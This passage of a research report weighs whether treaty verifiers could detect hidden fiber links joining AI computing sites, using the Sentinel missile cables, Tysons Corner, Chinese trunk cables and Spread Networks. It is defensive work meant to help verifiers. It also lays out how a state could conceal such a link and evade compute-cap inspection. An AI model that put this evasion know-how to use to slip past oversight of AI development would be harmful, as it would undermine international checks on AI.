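All of these periods are far shorter than the 39 months between Zayo's application in California and the start of digging there. The US also enacted a law in December 2026 to speed up permits for energy and broadband projects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (2026).

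Shorter notice in exchange for prompt alerts could be worthwhile for a verifier with access to the portals. If an alert arrives on the day a company applies, two months is enough time to request an inspection. A much older application does not help if nobody notices it in a county office. The verifier could also piece together a route from neighboring applications, as in England's register.

Neither law gives a foreign verifier that access. Without it, the verifier could not use the central search but would still face the shorter deadlines. A treaty would have to grant access explicitly and cover restricted entries and exempt works, since a government hiding a link would put its cable in one of those categories.

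## Cables built for the US military and intelligence agencies

A government that lays a cable for its own use can apply for the permits and also decide what the public may read about them. The amount disclosed differed greatly in two American cases. The Air Force is replacing the communication lines of its nuclear missile fields and has published plans for the work since 2020. At Tysons Corner, Virginia, a construction crew hit a fiber cable that nobody on the site knew about, and the men who came to claim it did not say who owned it.

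### New fiber for the Sentinel missile fields

The Sentinel is a nuclear missile that the US Air Force is developing to replace the Minuteman III, which has been in service since the early 1970s. The missiles will stand in 450 underground silos spread around F.E. Warren base in Wyoming, Malmstrom in Montana and Minot in North Dakota. Buried lines connect the existing silos to the centers where launch crews work, and the Air Force wants to replace old copper lines with fiber.

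The U.S. Air Force planned a cable that might one day carry an order to launch a nuclear missile. Few cables could be more sensitive, but the public learned about the project early. The *Notice of Intent To Prepare an Environmental Impact Statement* (2020) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, on September 25, 2020. The Air Force planned to build a short trial stretch in summer 2026 and start wider construction in spring 2027, so the notice came almost six years before the first digging was due. Zayo's application in California gave less warning.

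The U.S. Air Force originally planned to acquire easements for 3,126 miles of new utility corridors, the strips of land that hold the buried lines. This included 910 miles around F.E. Warren, 1,277 around Malmstrom and 939 around Minot. The Air Force also proposed to add lines within almost 4,900 miles of existing corridors. It named the towns where contractors would store materials and house workers, such as Kimball in Nebraska and Lewistown in Montana. An observer could have used those names to decide where to watch for crews.

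It is harder to find out how much of this the Air Force still intends to build. It released the final environmental impact statement on March 31, 2023, and on May 19 it signed a decision in favor of a version with fewer new corridors. Exchange Monitor's *Air Force authorizes start of construction on Sentinel support facilities* (2023) gave the new total as 2,500 miles, a cut of 626. It may have swapped the two numbers, because the decision appears to cut about 2,500 miles and keep 626. Two years later, the Air Force's web page still listed the original 3,126 miles. Because these figures differ by a factor of up to five, the size of the network has to be taken from the signed decision.

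### Delays and a second environmental review

In 2023 the Air Force expected to start deploying the system late that year. In early 2024 the projected cost rose so much that the Pentagon had to notify Congress and review the whole program. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that officials blamed construction rather than the missile. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos but found many of them too old or too expensive to upgrade, and in spring 2025 it decided to dig new ones.

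That decision made the 2023 environmental statement out of date. On October 9, 2026, the Air Force opened a supplemental review and gave the public 30 days to suggest what it should cover (Collier, 2026, *Air Force seeks public input on revised Sentinel plans for Montana*). Up to 120 of the 450 new silos may be on land the Air Force does not yet own.

The U.S. Air Force's page for landowners, *Sentinel Deployment & Minuteman III Decommissioning and Disposal*, was out of date in June 2026. It still gave August 2025 as the release date for the supplemental statement, though that review did not begin until four months later. The same page is the source for the spring 2027 start of fiber construction, so that date deserves some skepticism.

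The first review took 32 months from the opening notice to the decision. If the second took as long, it would finish in mid-2029. A supplement may go faster, and the Air Force might lay some cable under the 2023 decision before then, but it can hardly finish the line to a silo before choosing the silo's site. A verifier with a copy of the 2023 plans would also have to recheck them, because moving 120 silos means moving the ends of many cables.

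More recent contract notices show that the US Army Corps of Engineers, which handles much of the military's construction, is hiring companies for the F.E. Warren corridor. An early Department of Defense notice estimated the work at over $500 million. The Corps' *2026 SAME Missouri River JETS USACE Omaha District Forecasts* (2026) put it at over $1 billion, and the tender reproduced by G2Xchange is for $1.7 billion. Several companies would share that contract and compete for individual jobs under it.

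A related notice, summarized by Govly, describes jobs that could cover between 250 and more than 750 miles, with conduit, vaults, manholes, and borings under roads, rivers and railways. Each railway boring probably requires an agreement with a railroad, so the project would also leave records in private files. In September 2026 the search for builders moved to Montana with the Department of Defense's *Sources Sought Announcement / Industry Day for Sentinel Utility Corridor* (2026).

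### What the landowners know

The Corps also buys the easements. The first phase covers about 172 miles of land in 296 parcels, or 1.7 parcels per mile (Rich 2023, *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, Omaha District partners with U.S. Air Force*). At that density, a 100-mile link between two computing sites would cross about 170 parcels. Some owners have more than one parcel, but the builder would probably still deal with dozens of families and farm businesses.

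A Corps specialist tells each landowner how much land the Air Force wants and where. An independent appraiser estimates the land's value, a Corps appraiser checks the estimate, and the owner and the Corps negotiate before the Corps makes an offer. After construction, the owner can farm over the cable but cannot put up permanent structures there. The Air Force can return to patrol, repair or replace the cable.

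The Air Force already holds easements from its earlier cables for most of the land in the first phase. County land records may therefore contain few new documents even where crews dig a new trench. The same may be true along the railroads after the landowners' settlements.

The Air Force planned to notify landowners before construction began. On March 23, 2026, it held a public meeting in Kimball, Nebraska, about a 20-mile pilot stretch just north of the town. Colonel James Rodriguez, who directs the Sentinel program's launch systems, said crews would bury permanent conduit there that summer to test construction methods. Shields (2026), in *U.S. Air Force to hit major milestones on Sentinel Project this year*, reports that the meeting served as a 90-day notice to owners along the route. The Air Force would then send a letter 30 days before construction and visit each property seven days before.

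Crews would leave the conduit empty at first. Rodriguez explained that fiber lasts about 25 years, so the Air Force did not want to install it before it was needed. A state with an illicit purpose could do the same and give the same reason. An inspector who opened a vault would find only plastic pipe, and the state could add the fiber when it wanted to use the link.

### Why the Air Force published so much

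The environmental review law, NEPA, applies to the armed forces as well as to civilian agencies. The Air Force accepted that Sentinel was a major federal action with potentially significant effects, so it had to prepare a full impact statement and hold public hearings. It also had practical reasons to be open about the project. Builders need to know about the work to bid on it, farmers need to know when to move their cattle, and towns have to prepare for up to 3,000 temporary workers.

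The Air Force would also have gained little by hiding the cables' existence. The locations of the Minuteman silos have been public for decades, and anyone can guess that communication lines run between them and their launch centers. A state that joined two AI sites in breach of a per-site cap, by contrast, would need to keep the cable's existence secret. Sentinel is therefore good evidence of how many outsiders a long cable across private land involves, but much weaker evidence of whether the United States could hide a cable if it tried.

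The Air Force kept part of its draft environmental impact statement classified. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Other Supporting Documentation for the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2023) includes an August 2022 letter in which the Department of the Interior wrote that its comments "reflect only the unclassified portions" of the draft. Interior either had not seen the classified portions or would not discuss them in a public letter. Their subject is not public. It could be the communication network, but it could just as well be the missile or its security.

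The construction drawings are less strictly protected. Companies bidding for the F.E. Warren contract must price a sample project whose drawings and specifications contain Controlled Unclassified Information, a government label for material that is sensitive but not classified. Bidders must request access to these documents. The public can learn the approximate length of the corridor and the construction methods, but only selected companies receive the details an engineer would need.

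### The cable at Tysons Corner

Tysons Corner is a business district outside Washington, a few miles from Central Intelligence Agency headquarters. *Secret Government Communications Cables Buried Around Washington, DC* (Schneier, 2009) quotes at length from a 2009 Washington Post report about construction there.

A few years earlier, a crew working on an office building cut into a fiber cable that nobody knew was there. Aaron Georgelas, whose company was developing the site, recalled three black SUVs driving up within moments. Half a dozen men in suits got out, and one said, "You just hit our line." Georgelas assumed they were from the federal government and that the cable was "black wire", a secure line for intelligence work.

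The first part of this account is fairly believable. A developer would remember an accident that interrupted his project, and he had no obvious reason to invent the visitors. The number of cars and the speed of their arrival are less certain, because he was describing the scene years later and it is unclear from the published extract whether he saw it himself. The men did not tell him who owned the cable, so his view was only an assumption, and no agency confirmed it in the extract.

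Paul Goguen, the engineer in charge of moving utility lines for a new Metro railway through Tysons, had heard about the black SUVs. He said others had warned his team that if they hit one of these lines, "the company responsible" would appear before they could make a phone call. This suggests that people in the local construction business expected such visits. But Goguen was repeating what others had told him, possibly about the same incident, and "company" could mean a private owner or a contractor.

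The quick response does not settle the question. Any operator can detect a broken fiber at once because the signal stops, and standard test equipment measures the distance to the break. Getting people there within minutes requires a team nearby, which fits an intelligence agency better than most telephone companies. Responding so quickly may also have made the line harder to keep secret. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that an adversary could identify important government lines by cutting cables and noting which cuts brought people in suits.

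A cable's absence from a map also doesn't show that the government hid it. Another reader posted more of the Post's article, in which Goguen estimated that the Metro project had already hit three dozen lines. His team had searched land records and maps and dug more than 600 test holes beforehand. Ordinary commercial cables were sometimes missing from the utility maps too.

It is also unknown who laid the Georgelas cable and when, where it began and ended, and how many fibers it had. Nobody in the published account says whether it had a permit. A highway agency could have had one on file under a telephone company's name, which would explain why the builders were surprised and why there was no fuss when crews dug the original trench.

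The incident makes it plausible that a cable in a busy district can go unnoticed for years. Tysons already had a great deal of fiber in the ground, and one more trench would not have attracted attention. The incident is weak evidence about whether anyone could lay 100 miles of cable through open country unnoticed. It also illustrates a drawback of secrecy. An owner who keeps a cable off the maps gets no warning through locate requests, so the next excavator may hit it.

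### Legal ways to close the records

US law lets the government keep construction records from the public in several ways. These methods differ in how many people outside the government still know about the cable and whether those people are free to talk about it.

Federal rules long allowed an agency to put the classified parts of an environmental review in an annex and publish the rest. The Supreme Court went further in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), a case about whether the Navy was storing nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii. It ruled that the Navy did not have to publish an impact statement, or reveal whether it had written one, because the underlying facts were classified. The agency's planners, and any consultants with security clearances who worked on a secret review, would still know about it. Wildlife officials might too, as they began meeting the Air Force about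 Sentinel in May 2020, four months before the public notice. But anyone with a clearance could face prosecution for telling a foreign inspector about classified work.

The Freedom of Information Act lets people request federal records, but it has nine exemptions. One covers classified information, and another covers material protected by a separate law, such as the one that lets the Defense Department withhold security information about its critical infrastructure. Another exemption protects companies' confidential business information, which could cover a carrier's contract with an agency. The label on the Sentinel drawings is not an exemption, so an official who refused to release them would have to rely on one of these. An agency can also refuse to confirm that a record exists.

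The act also forbids intelligence agencies to release records under it to foreign governments or their representatives, which would hinder a foreign verifier. Federal contracting law does not require an agency to advertise a contract if the notice would reveal the agency's needs and compromise national security.

When an agency withholds a record under one of these exemptions, the officials and contractors who produced it still have it, and members of the congressional committees that oversee the agency may be able to see it. State and local offices follow their own disclosure laws. If a county issued a road permit, its staff have already read the application, and federal officials would have to persuade the county or a court to keep it from the public.

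Building on federal land avoids many of those local files, because states and counties generally cannot require a federal agency to get their permission unless Congress allows it. Congress has allowed it for much pollution control. In the Sentinel file, for example, comments by the Environmental Protection Agency refer to a Montana air permit for Malmstrom and a water permit covering nine silos in Colorado. A fiber trench would not necessarily need either kind of permit.

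A large military reservation would offer the most privacy. White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico is about 100 miles long, so a link that long could fit inside it without crossing a private farm. Only the range's staff, the construction crews and anyone who studied satellite images of the area would know about it. Most long routes could not stay on federal land. Even in the West, most of Zayo's route from Prineville to Reno lay outside Bureau of Land Management land.

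If a cable route crosses private land and the owner will not sell, the government can take an easement by eminent domain (compulsory purchase). In the faster procedure, it files a declaration in a federal court and deposits the sum it thinks the land is worth. It owns the easement from that moment, and the court settles the final price later. This procedure requires more paperwork, because the declaration must include the public purpose and a description and plan of the land. A judge might agree to seal a sensitive file, but the landowner and any tenant or lender would still know about the easement, and none of them would normally have a security clearance or a duty to keep it secret.

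A government that wanted secrecy would therefore do better to avoid private land or to have a telephone company build the cable in the company's name. The company could file ordinary permit applications for a commercial route, and only a few people in the company and the government would need to know who had reserved the fibers.

### How quickly crews could lay 100 miles

If a state kept all the paperwork secret, a verifier would have to notice the construction itself. The Air Force expects its crews to install about one mile of fiber line per day, but it does not say how many crews that takes. If one mile is the combined output of several crews, the following estimate is optimistic.

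If a crew lays one mile per working day, it needs 100 working days, or 20 five-day weeks, to lay a 100-mile link. Ten crews dividing the work evenly need ten working days, or two weeks. The second row of the table uses the slower pace assumed earlier for the English and European examples.

| Pace of each crew | One crew | Ten crews |
|---|---|---|
| One mile per day | 20 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 100 meters per day | About 6 years | About 32 weeks |

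The two figures differ so much because they describe different conditions. Crews can work in long, uninterrupted stretches across open farmland, but in a public road they have to manage traffic, work around other utilities' lines and repair the surface. A state in a hurry would have good reason to choose farmland, even though it would have to deal with more landowners.

Work on real projects rarely divides evenly among crews. One crew may be delayed by a river or hard rock while the others finish on time, and the link cannot work until every section is complete. At Zayo's overall pace in California, 100 miles would take about 11 months. Two weeks is best treated as a lower limit for the digging, and the builder would still need time to splice and test the fiber and equip one or two amplifier sites.

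Notices to landowners would give more warning, if the builder sent them. With 90 days' notice, as for Sentinel, ten crews would finish digging about 15 weeks after the owners first learned the construction date. Without notices, an observer who checked the area once a month could miss the digging entirely, although the disturbed soil might stay visible for longer.

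## China: state-owned builders, tenders and secrecy law

The Chinese state owns the country's three main telecom carriers (China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom), its national railway and its grid companies, and it wants them to build long-distance cable. In February 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a program to process data from the crowded east in western regions with plentiful renewable power. It has eight computing hubs and ten data center clusters (Hanso, *More Than Meets the AI*, 2025). A later government plan, translated by Georgetown University's research center CSET, called for direct connections between the hubs' clusters by 2025, with delays at most 1.5 times the theoretical minimum.

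Connections like these can carry AI training. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* describes a distributed training test with a 177-billion-parameter model, 1,024 chips and 500 km of installed fiber. A verifier in China would therefore have to find a forbidden link among many lawful cables that could also carry training.

### The cable from Xi'an to Chongqing

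One of those cables is China Telecom's new trunk line from Xi'an to Chongqing. Only the Chongqing end is in one of the eight hubs, but state media present the cable as part of the national computing network. The first public report to describe the work appears to be *Another Trillion-Yuan Investment Cycle Begins* (2026), published on June 16 by the state broadcaster's CCTV News. By then crews were already laying the cable in a trough beside the tracks of a new high-speed railway. Yao Zhiyong, who directs the project, said carriers used to lay cable along national highways but now prefer high-speed railways, which are often the shortest route and are closed to the public.

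CCTV did not identify the railway, but two new lines through the Qinling mountains south of Xi'an were nearly ready at the time. The line to Shiyan opened on June 30, while the line to Ankang was still in testing, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *Four Steel Dragons Across the Qinling and Daba Mountains* (2026). The cable is probably beside the Ankang line, because that line is the northern section of a railway to Chongqing and the Shiyan line heads southeast toward Wuhan.

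Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026), the English version on a Chinese government website, says the cable crosses the mountains "along an east-west route", but the Chinese original says the mountains run east to west. A verifier who relied on the translation might look for a cable at right angles to the real one.

If the cable follows the railway all the way, crews cannot have finished it yet, because the southern part of the line is still being built. Engineers switched on the power along the northern 171 km of the roughly 739 km line on June 17 (Qi, *Power Supply Completed on the Xi'an–Ankang Railway*, 2026), and that section opened on September 28. On the southern section, crews were still breaking through a tunnel in mid-November (Xinhuanet, *Extra-Large Tunnel Completed on the Xi'an–Chongqing Railway*, 2026). In October, Li wrote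 in *Sichuan Railways Progress over the National Day Holiday* (2026) that all 65 tunnels there were through, but also described one with 20 meters left to dig. China Telecom may have chosen another route for the southern part, or may be waiting for the track.

The table lists the records found for the cable. "None" means that web searches for the route by name found no record. Such searches can easily miss notices on the carriers' own tender websites.

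| Record | What is public | Possible innocent reason for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | General plans for backbone cables | Plans may leave out individual routes |
| National project approval | None | The ministry may not publish the file |
| Tender and award | None | The carrier may have bought cable in bulk, or the notice may be on its own website |
| Railway agreement | None | It is a contract between two companies |
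| Highway permit | None | Most of the route may be inside the railway corridor |
| Environmental filing | None | Fiber cable normally needs no such review |
| Local notices | Notices about the railway's power lines | Residents near the track may not need a separate notice about the cable |
| Press reports | CCTV's report of June 16, 2026 and later versions | |

A verifier can learn from the general plans how much money the state intends to spend and which regions have priority, but little about a cable's route. On July 18, 2026, China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, said the company was building a "new eight vertical, eight horizontal" network of backbone cables (TMTPost, *China Telecom Chairman Ke Ruiwen*, 2026). Two days later the State Council, China's cabinet, reviewed the construction of six national networks, including one for computing and one for communications (Xinhua News Agency,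 2026). The national *Five-Year Plan for the Information and Communications Industry* (2026) puts investment in information infrastructure at 3.8 trillion yuan. Shaanxi, the province around Xi'an, has its own telecom plan, the Shaanxi Communications Administration's *Five-Year Plan for the Information and Communications Industry* (2021).

Public records therefore provided no advance notice of work on this cable. CCTV's report came three and a half months before the northern railway section opened, but neither CCTV nor China Telecom appears to have said when the cable entered service. The railway is a better early warning, because the press covers a new high-speed line for years before it opens. A verifier could assume that any such line may carry a trunk cable and ask about the cable before the track is finished.

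### Who has to approve a cable

A trunk cable in China needs approval from the national government. The State Council's 2016 list of investment projects that require approval assigns domestic trunk networks to the industry regulator, which for telecoms is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry normally has 20 working days to decide and can take up to 40 more. Unless a project involves state secrets, officials handle its application on a national website, which gives the project a code.

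The builder then needs permission along the route:

- **Roads.** To bury cable beside or under a highway, or attach it to a highway bridge, the builder sends the highway authority a design, a safety assessment and an emergency plan. The authority has 20 working days to decide. It needs the traffic police to agree if the work affects road safety, and on a toll road it consults the operating company.
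- **Railways.** A protection zone extends 10 to 20 meters from the foot of a high-speed line's embankment. Anyone who wants to dig there needs the railway company's consent and must sign a safety agreement with it. The railway sends its own staff to supervise.
- **Land.** Urban land belongs to the state and most farmland to village collectives. A builder who needs farmland during construction applies to the county's natural resources office and signs a contract with the collective.
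- **Environment.** The 2021 list of projects that need an environmental review excludes fiber from its category for urban pipes and has no obvious category for a long-distance cable. Work in a nature reserve may need separate permission.

The environmental rule removes the kind of file that had the most detail on Zayo's cable in Oregon and California. The highway deadline is also short, so a builder could have both approvals in about eight weeks if the ministry and the highway authority each took their normal 20 working days, one after the other.

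State ownership changes this process most on the railways. Privately owned US railroads sometimes take disputes with carriers to court, but two Chinese state companies can settle theirs through the officials who supervise them both. A railway can also approve its own projects. According to its tender notice, China Railway Beijing Group approved the feasibility study for a fiber monitoring system in 2022, then invited bids as the project's owner. The system is for signal cables on a passenger line northwest of Beijing and will use a digital map of the fibers to locate faults. If a similar system covers carriers' cables, its records would be among the best a verifier could request.

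A carrier may not need a new path. The grid companies run fiber inside the wire that protects their transmission lines from lightning, and could lend some of that fiber to a computing site that buys their electricity. In February 2025 the China Association of Communication Enterprises circulated a draft standard for telecom cables that share other industries' lines, *Technical Specifications for Communication Cables Sharing Cross-Industry Lines* (2025). This suggests sharing is common enough for engineers to want rules for it.

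Despite their common ownership, these organizations have separate interests. The carriers compete for customers, the railway has its own budget, and a county highway bureau has to answer for damage to its road. So they still write contracts and keep files to protect themselves, but a verifier loses the chance that one of them will publish a file to win an argument with another.

### What tenders disclose

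Chinese law generally requires open bidding for large telecom infrastructure projects, except those that involve state secrets or national security. The builder must publish a tender notice, give companies at least 20 days to bid, and then publish the leading candidates for at least three days before signing a contract. A public tender should therefore appear more than three weeks before the contract.

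Carriers buy much of their cable in bulk, so their purchase notices are a poor guide to routes. *China Mobile's G.654 Cable Purchase* (Jiujiu, 2026) reports that on June 29, 2026, China Mobile named three suppliers of cable "for high-speed rail". The order was for about 6,223 km of cable containing 649,400 km of fiber, which works out to an average of 104 fibers per cable. Delivery was to take one or two years.

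That average is enough to estimate capacity. A cable with 104 fibers has 52 pairs, and if each pair carried the 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s that Epoch AI assumes, the cable could carry about 2.7 petabits per second. A trillion-parameter model trained with ordinary data parallelism would need less than one pair. But the report on the award does not list the railways, so readers could not use it to identify which two cities the cable would connect.

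China Telecom's cable for Chongqing could have come from a similar order. CFi's *Carriers' AI Data Center Tenders Grow* (2026), a short item for investors, mentions the company's 10.9-billion-yuan purchase of outdoor cable. Bulk orders also make dates unreliable. Wen Ku, head of China's communications standards association, said in October that some large purchases had failed in the first round because the price limits were too low (Zhou, *AI Computing Drives Optical Communications*, 2026). The buyers had to raise the limits and try again, so the first notice for a cable may be for an order that never went through.

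Construction permits miss new links that run over existing cable, but equipment tenders can give some warning of them. In October or November 2023, China Mobile invited bids worth about 3.63 billion yuan for equipment to send 400 Gbit/s per channel between provinces, according to *400G All-Optical Backbone Begins Commercial Use* (Zhang, 2023). The first link, from Beijing to Inner Mongolia, was in service by March 2024, four or five months after the tender, according to an announcement by the supplier ZTE in Signal Integrity Journal. China Mobile expected to connect all eight hubs by mid-2024, according to a Huawei article in Total Telecom.

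Some cables enter the public record only when they are finished. Huang's *From "Data Warehouse" to "Computing Factory"* describes a low-loss cable that runs from Guiyang through Guilin to Guangzhou and connects the Guizhou hub with the one around Hong Kong and Guangzhou. Huang's team worked on the project, which cut latency by 33%, but the paper gives no construction dates. The high-speed railway between Guiyang and Guangzhou also passes through Guilin, so the cable may follow it.

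A published lease can reveal a fiber connection that required no new digging. The Qingpu branch of the Shanghai Public Security Bureau agreed to pay China Telecom 7,558,656 yuan (about $1 million) for a year's use of fiber cable. The published contract includes both parties' addresses and contacts and even the carrier's bank account number. But it gives the place of service only as "locations designated by" the police, so it doesn't show where the fiber runs.

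### Who decides that a project is secret

China's rules on open government information, last revised in 2019, require agencies to publish development plans, the results of permit applications, and the approval and progress of major construction projects. Individuals and organizations can also request documents, and an agency must answer within 20 working days, which it can extend by another 20. Applicants must prove their identity, and it is unclear from the rules whether foreigners can apply.

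Officials decide whether to release each document. The Inner Mongolia government's *Five-Year Plan for the Digital Economy* (2021), for example, has a line under the date marking it for public release. Agencies may not release state secrets, or anything they think would endanger national security, public safety, economic security or social stability. They can also withhold drafts and internal discussions, and must usually withhold trade secrets if disclosure would harm the company concerned. The rules apply mainly to government agencies, so a request to China Telecom or a railway company for its construction contract would probably fail even if the contract contained no secrets.

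The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets took effect on May 1, 2024. The subjects it covers include defense, science and technology, and "economic and social development". A link between computing sites could fall under any of these. The national secrecy administration works with other central agencies to define the detailed categories, while the Central Military Commission does so for the armed forces. Within an agency or company, the head and the head's appointees decide whether a particular matter is secret.

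They can classify information only up to the level their organization is authorized to use. Central and provincial bodies can classify at all three levels, and city governments at the lower two. Either can delegate this power to others, including state companies. Secrecy normally lasts no more than 30, 20 or 10 years, depending on the level. The national or provincial secrecy administration settles disputes over whether something is secret. In the United States, by contrast, a requester can ask a judge to review a classification.

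Three parts of the law are particularly relevant to cable records. An office that works on someone else's secret project must classify the documents it produces at the same level. Agencies must also protect ordinary data that become secret when combined, which could apply to local permits that are harmless individually but together show a route. The 2024 revision added a provision on "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked.

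If a ministry wanted a secret cable between two sites, it would classify the project, and the telecom regulator would approve it without using the national website. The carrier would choose contractors with security clearances instead of inviting bids. The railway and any county office on the route would mark their papers secret and refuse requests for them. Each step would be legal, and none would require forging a document.

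As in the United States, it would be simpler to have a carrier build the cable openly and keep only the ministry's use of it secret.

### What outsiders have found in Chinese records

Researchers outside China have used official purchasing notices to learn a great deal about other sensitive subjects. Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg (2020), in ChinaFile magazine's *State of Surveillance*, analyzed about 76,000 notices to show how local governments were buying cameras, face recognition and other monitoring systems. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy (2021), in CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, used nearly 350 equipment contracts from the Chinese military and defense companies to study what kinds of AI they were buying. So even buyers in sensitive fields publish notices, though neither study could count purchases that officials kept off public websites.

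Access from abroad has since narrowed. In April 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, suspended foreign subscribers' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that the data company Wind had restricted overseas clients' access, and that American think-tank reports based on public Chinese data had prompted the crackdown. Neither service archives cable permits, but the restrictions are evidence that Chinese officials and companies will close a source once foreigners make good use of it. A verifier that published its methods should expect to lose access to its sources in the same way.

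Local records on data centers, where these links can end, are still often detailed. Envision (Ulanqab)'s *Environmental Impact Report Form* (2025) covers the 220-kilovolt substation of an AI computing park in Inner Mongolia. It gives the coordinates to a fraction of an arcsecond, the project code, the office that handled the project and a contact's telephone number. A similar report from Datong in Shanxi province, Shanxi Zhongyun Zhigu Data Technology's *Environmental Impact Report Form* (2026), is labeled as a public version and leaves the coordinates blank without explanation. Two reports from different provinces are too few to show a trend.

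The first four digits of a project code give the year and month of registration, which helps to date a site. China Unicom's data center substation in Chongqing has a code beginning 2308, for August 2023. The city's environment office accepted the project's environmental report 26 months later, on October 14, 2025, and allowed five working days for comments, according to its Liangjiang New Area branch's *Notice of Accepted Environmental Reports* (2025). A China Telecom site near Guangzhou has a code from June 2022 and received its final planning clearance in October 2024, according to the Guangzhou Planning and Natural Resources Bureau's *Planning Verification* (2024). A researcher could also use the code to connect documents from different offices when a project's name changes.

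Satellite images provide evidence that does not depend on what Chinese websites make available. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that one site in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to 123,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the equivalent of 81,000 for another site in the same region. The two sites are close enough for joint training of the kind China Telecom tested, but the images cannot show whether a cable between them is carrying gradients.

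### How to read a missing record

A search may find no permit or tender for a cable because the state hid the record, the website that holds it blocks foreign visitors, the law never required one, or the searcher used the wrong name. For the Xi'an–Chongqing cable, secrecy is the least likely explanation, since the state broadcaster filmed the work and interviewed the man in charge.

A missing tender notice is stronger evidence of a secret cable when searches usually find notices for lawful ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that searches find notices for 40% of lawful cables and 5% of secret ones. Notices would then be missing for 60% of lawful cables and 95% of secret ones, so a missing notice would be only about 1.6 times as likely for a secret cable as for a lawful one. If searches found notices for 95% of lawful cables, a missing notice would be 19 times as likely for a secret cable.

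A verifier could measure how often searches find records of real cables by testing them on several dozen cables that Chinese carriers have announced. It would look for each kind of record from both inside and outside China. Records found only from inside would show how much blocked access limits searches from outside. Records of these announced cables that are missing from both searches would show which gaps to ignore. The sample should be easy to assemble, since CCTV counts more than 70 high-capacity routes between computing centers as of March 2026.

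Press reports cannot reliably fill the gaps. Gizmodo reports that CENI, a research network that many AI companies use, is 34,175 miles long, but Bork's *China tests CENI, its new data highway* gives a length of about 8,078 miles. The two may be counting different things. Zhou reports that the capacity AI companies and others use on CENI rose from 4.3 to 20.8 terabits per second in ten months, but operators can add that much capacity by installing new equipment on existing fiber.

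### Many people would know, but few could talk

Many people would still know about a secret cable along a railway, including the carrier's planners and provincial branches, the telecom ministry, the railway company, the design institute, the cable factory and the crews. More than 40,000 people worked on railway projects in Sichuan over the October 2026 holiday, according to Li. Few of them would have been involved with telecom cable, but those working on the same stretch could see one going into the trough. If the route left the railway, highway officials and villagers would see it too.

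Most of these people would know only that a carrier had laid another trunk cable. The crew could lay it without knowing what was at each end, and factory workers would not need to know the route. Perhaps a few dozen people at the carrier, the ministry and the two computing sites would understand that the cable joined sites an agreement required to stay separate.

A foreign verifier would find those people the hardest to reach. Staff who handle state secrets need permission to travel abroad, and limits on their work and travel continue for a time after they leave those jobs. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security even if they are not state secrets. An engineer who gave a foreign inspector a route map could go to prison, and so could a local researcher who assembled one from public notices. China has no independent press or courts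 to protect them. A villager who noticed the digging would have no obvious way or reason to contact a verifier.

A treaty could give inspectors access that does not depend on informants. They could ask the telecom ministry for its list of approved trunk cables and each railway company for its agreements with carriers, then look for cables that appear in only one set of records. The government controls both sets and could alter them together, but the cables in the trackside troughs are harder to alter. When high-speed lines close for maintenance at night, an inspector could lift a trough cover, count the cables and check the number against the records. Railway staff would have to identify each cable's owner, and the inspector would then need to follow any unexplained cable to both ends.

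## How scattered permits became knowledge of a route: Spread Networks, InterTubes and Oregon

In China, one government could alter every record of a secret cable, but in the United States thousands of separate offices and companies hold the records, and anyone tracing a route has to piece them together. People have traced cables this way when they already knew the owner or the endpoints. Without either, they have missed a major cable or had to guess what a cable was for.

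### A secret cable from Chicago to New York

Spread Networks built an 825-mile fiber cable between Chicago and the New York area for high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell shares within milliseconds. Large price moves tend to start in Chicago's futures market, so a trader who learns of one first can profit from it in New York. The company worked on the route for several years before unveiling it on June 22, 2010 (Hardy, 2010, *Spread Networks to debut low latency New York to Chicago dark fiber*).

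Telephone companies had traditionally followed railway lines between Chicago and New York. Spread wanted the shortest possible path, so it obtained permits to blast rock and dig a new trench, according to WatersTechnology's *Spread Networks Lights Chicago-NY Link*. In Pennsylvania, crews dug beside public roads with the approval of PennDOT, the state's transportation department. The company presumably needed similar approvals in Indiana and Ohio, which the route also crossed. This path therefore involved more public paperwork than a railway route, but Spread still kept the secret.

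Many people knew that someone was laying cable. Shortly before January 2010, the local news site GantNews reported that work would soon begin on a fiber line through Lawrence Township in central Pennsylvania. A representative of InfraSource, the construction contractor, had told the township's supervisors about it. The article mentions PennDOT's approval, the start date and a telephone hotline for residents. The project would create 420 jobs in Pennsylvania and use more than 20 local firms.

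However, the report calls the project "Northeastern ITS" and describes the cable as a telecommunications backbone for communities in northern Pennsylvania. It does not mention Spread, share traders or Chicago. More than two years later, Northeastern ITS (2012) announced in a press release that it was a subsidiary of Spread and would provide a 10 Gbit/s connection to the small city of Franklin. The township had therefore heard an incomplete but not necessarily false description. Zayo's papers for its Oregon to Nevada cable were incomplete in the same way.

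Cyclists near Boalsburg, further east, saw crews close a lane of Route 45 and dig a trench between the road and the farms. Michael Lewis met them in January 2014 and describes the ride in *Riding the Wall Street Trail*, the epilogue of his book *Flash Boys*. A local government official had told them it was a government project to bring fast internet to colleges. Lewis does not say whether the official was guessing or repeating someone else's story. One of the cyclists asked how a private line could get access to a public right-of-way, a question that would have been more useful in 2010.

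The trade press had heard persistent rumors of a secret cable between the two cities. Telecom Ramblings had attributed them to two other companies, Intellifiber and Allied Fiber, and learned about Spread only when a reader sent a link to Spread's new website. Service was due to start that July, so by then it was too late for anyone to question the project before digging began. A verifier who had understood the GantNews report would have had about six months' warning before service started, and PennDOT's file must have been older than that report.

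### Why the permits did not expose it

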